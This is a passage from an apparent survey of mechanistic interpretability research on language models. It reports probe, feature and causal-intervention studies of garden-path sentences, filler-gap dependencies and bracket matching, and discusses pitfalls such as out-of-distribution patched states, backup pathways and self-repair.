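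The Gemma results show why comparing only two tokens can mislead. In NP/S sentences, the intervention raised the probability of the full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and left "was" with a probability of about one in a billion. The full stop was then 4 million times as probable as "was", a difference of 22 bits. But the two tokens together had less than half a percent of the probability, so the model mostly predicted other tokens, which the full next-token distribution would have shown.

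The selected features also explain only part of the models' behaviour. Hanna and Mueller measured this with faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains when only the selected features are active. A value of 1 would mean that the full difference remains.

| Model | NP/Z | NP/S |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The value of 3.48 probably means that the selection left out many features that favour the garden-path reading. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma.

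Hanna and Mueller also trained probes like those of Eisape and colleagues and identified the features that most affected the probes' outputs. In layers 3 and 4 of Pythia, these features included 35% to 45% of those that influenced the model's own predictions, compared with almost none expected by chance. The probes therefore relied partly on information that the model uses.

#### Answering questions about the sentence

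Hanna and Mueller wanted to test whether Gemma answers questions about a garden-path sentence using the same analysis it used to read the sentence, as a person might. They asked it questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about NP/S sentences and 70.9% of those about NP/Z sentences. Pythia scored 50%, no better than guessing.

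The features that influenced Gemma's answers barely overlapped with those that influenced its next-word predictions (0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z). Many of the features that influenced its answers just promoted "Yes" or "No". Both lists of features were incomplete, so the lack of overlap is not conclusive by itself. But removing the most influential garden-path features for NP/S left accuracy on NP/S questions at 83.3%, and the same test for NP/Z changed at most one answer in 48.

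However, removing features found in MV/RR sentences changed accuracy on NP/Z questions to 79.2% or 60.4%, depending on which reading the features favoured, so the two tasks may share some features.

Ding found a similar separation in larger models. For each sentence, Ding measured how often a model wrongly said that the man hunted the deer, and how much the abandoned reading affected the model's predictions in the next sentence. Across ten models, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. A wrong answer about a garden-path sentence is therefore weak evidence about the hidden states that guide the model's later predictions.

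### Filler–gap dependencies

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" but comes earlier, leaving a gap after the verb. Linguists call this a filler–gap dependency. It also occurs in relative clauses, questions and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models handle seven such constructions in the same way. They used DAS on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him", while "I know who the man liked" can end with a full stop. Patching from the second sentence into the first should therefore make a full stop more likely. The score is the change in log-odds:

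log [p′(.)/p′(him)] − log [p(.)/p(him)]

where p′ is a probability after patching and p is the original.

DAS trains its direction to produce the desired answer, so it should be expected to work on the training construction. The stronger evidence is that directions learned from some constructions also worked on others. They had significantly less effect on two controls: subject–verb agreement, and sentences with the same choice between a full stop and "him" but no filler. The smaller effect on the second control means the directions weren't simply making full stops more likely.

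The shared mechanism had limits. Directions transferred better when both fillers were animate ("who") or both were inanimate ("what"), although animacy makes no difference to the grammar in most linguistic theories. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, became much weaker around the first verb and partly recovered by the second verb.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the method to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words of the kind that children encounter. They conclude that models may develop shared filler–gap mechanisms even from this little data, but that the mechanisms vary with the words and the construction. The models also needed far more data than children do.

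### Properties that a probe can read but the model barely uses

Other interventions have had much less effect than one would expect from the probes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. In the string "([{}])", for example, the first closing bracket must match "{". Probes estimated the nesting depth from the hidden states with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder tasks, but removing the directions that the probes used didn't reduce the models' accuracy.

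When the researchers instead blocked attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. In a small model trained on subject–verb agreement, blocking attention from the verb to the subject also hurt accuracy, reducing it to chance in three of four training runs.

Further interventions on the vectors that determine attention suggested that depth and distance help the bracket models find the right bracket. The study shows that removing a probe's direction from the hidden state can be a poor test of whether the property matters to the model.

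*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model. The study ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways: by how closely they matched a probe for true and false statements, and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features they shared flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

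Graded properties can also differ in how much the model uses them. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied vectors that represent a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another. Changing the strength of this preference changed which structures the model later favoured. The same vectors contained an error signal that could in theory explain how models adapt to recent sentences, but the model didn't use it when producing text.

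### States outside the usual range

A patched hidden state may be one that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with hidden states that all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention also move hidden states away from their usual distribution in practice.

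This does no harm if later layers ignore the unusual part of the state. But it could activate neurons that have no effect on ordinary text, and these might produce the expected answer by a mechanism the model never normally uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added neurons with thresholds just above the highest value that any test sentence reached, so the neurons did nothing until an intervention pushed the state past the threshold. They could then tell which interventions had succeeded only because of the added neurons by switching those neurons off.

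In a task where the model chose "he" or "she", two common measures of how far a patched state is from natural ones identified the misleading successes with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46. This is worse than guessing, because the misleading states tended to be closer to natural ones than the genuine successes were. Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the effect disappeared worked much better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. This test was unreliable when the hidden pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

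DAS often found the added pathways, because it searches for any direction that gives the right answer. In the pronoun task, when the added pathways used neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring for the filler–gap results, which also came from Pythia, although the tasks were different and the test can miss some pathways. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions relied on such neurons in one agreement test, where Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the direction most likely to be genuine.

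### Backup pathways

An intervention may also have no effect because the model has another source for the same information. Suppose the logit of "was" equals the larger of two signals that the subject is singular, one read directly from "key" and the other passed on by a later word. If both signals are 3, removing either one leaves the logit at 3. Only removing both would show that the model uses them. Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair.

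In Ding's experiments with corrected statements, nine models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then completed "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of them, the withdrawn day still influenced the answer, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner.

In six of the nine models, preventing the final position from attending to the first statement did not remove this influence. It disappeared only when Ding prevented every later position from attending to that statement. The information had reached the final position through the words in between, including the correction itself. The direct test alone would have suggested that the first statement no longer mattered.

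### Effects on later words

Researchers often score an intervention by the probability of the next token, but a hidden state can affect much later words. In the garden-path experiments, for example, Ding scored the sentence after the garden path.

To locate the abandoned reading in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", Ding replaced only the states at "the deer", in every layer, with states from the version with a comma, where the deer is clearly a subject. This left 37% of the abandoned reading's influence on the next sentence across nine models, including the two large ones in which almost none of the influence survived. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" instead left all of the influence.

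In a further control, the new states came from another context in which the deer still looked like an object. Between 70% and 111% of the influence remained, which showed that the replacement wasn't simply damaging the model. In two of the models, replacing the states at "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so a distance measured there would be a poor guide to this influence.

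A probe could tell whether "the deer" was an object or a subject with 96% to 99% accuracy in all seven models tested. But in four of them, shifting the states along the probe's direction reduced the influence no more than random shifts did. The models apparently used a representation spread over several directions, even though the probe could read the information easily from one.

Even a score on later words can miss an effect if it covers only one of them. Ding found a 0.72-nat effect on the log-odds of an object in the next sentence, but the surprisal of that sentence's disambiguating word changed by only 0.05 nats on average. Ding attributes this small change to two effects that nearly cancel: the abandoned reading makes the model more likely to predict another object, while the unexpected "ran" makes it more likely to predict another garden path.
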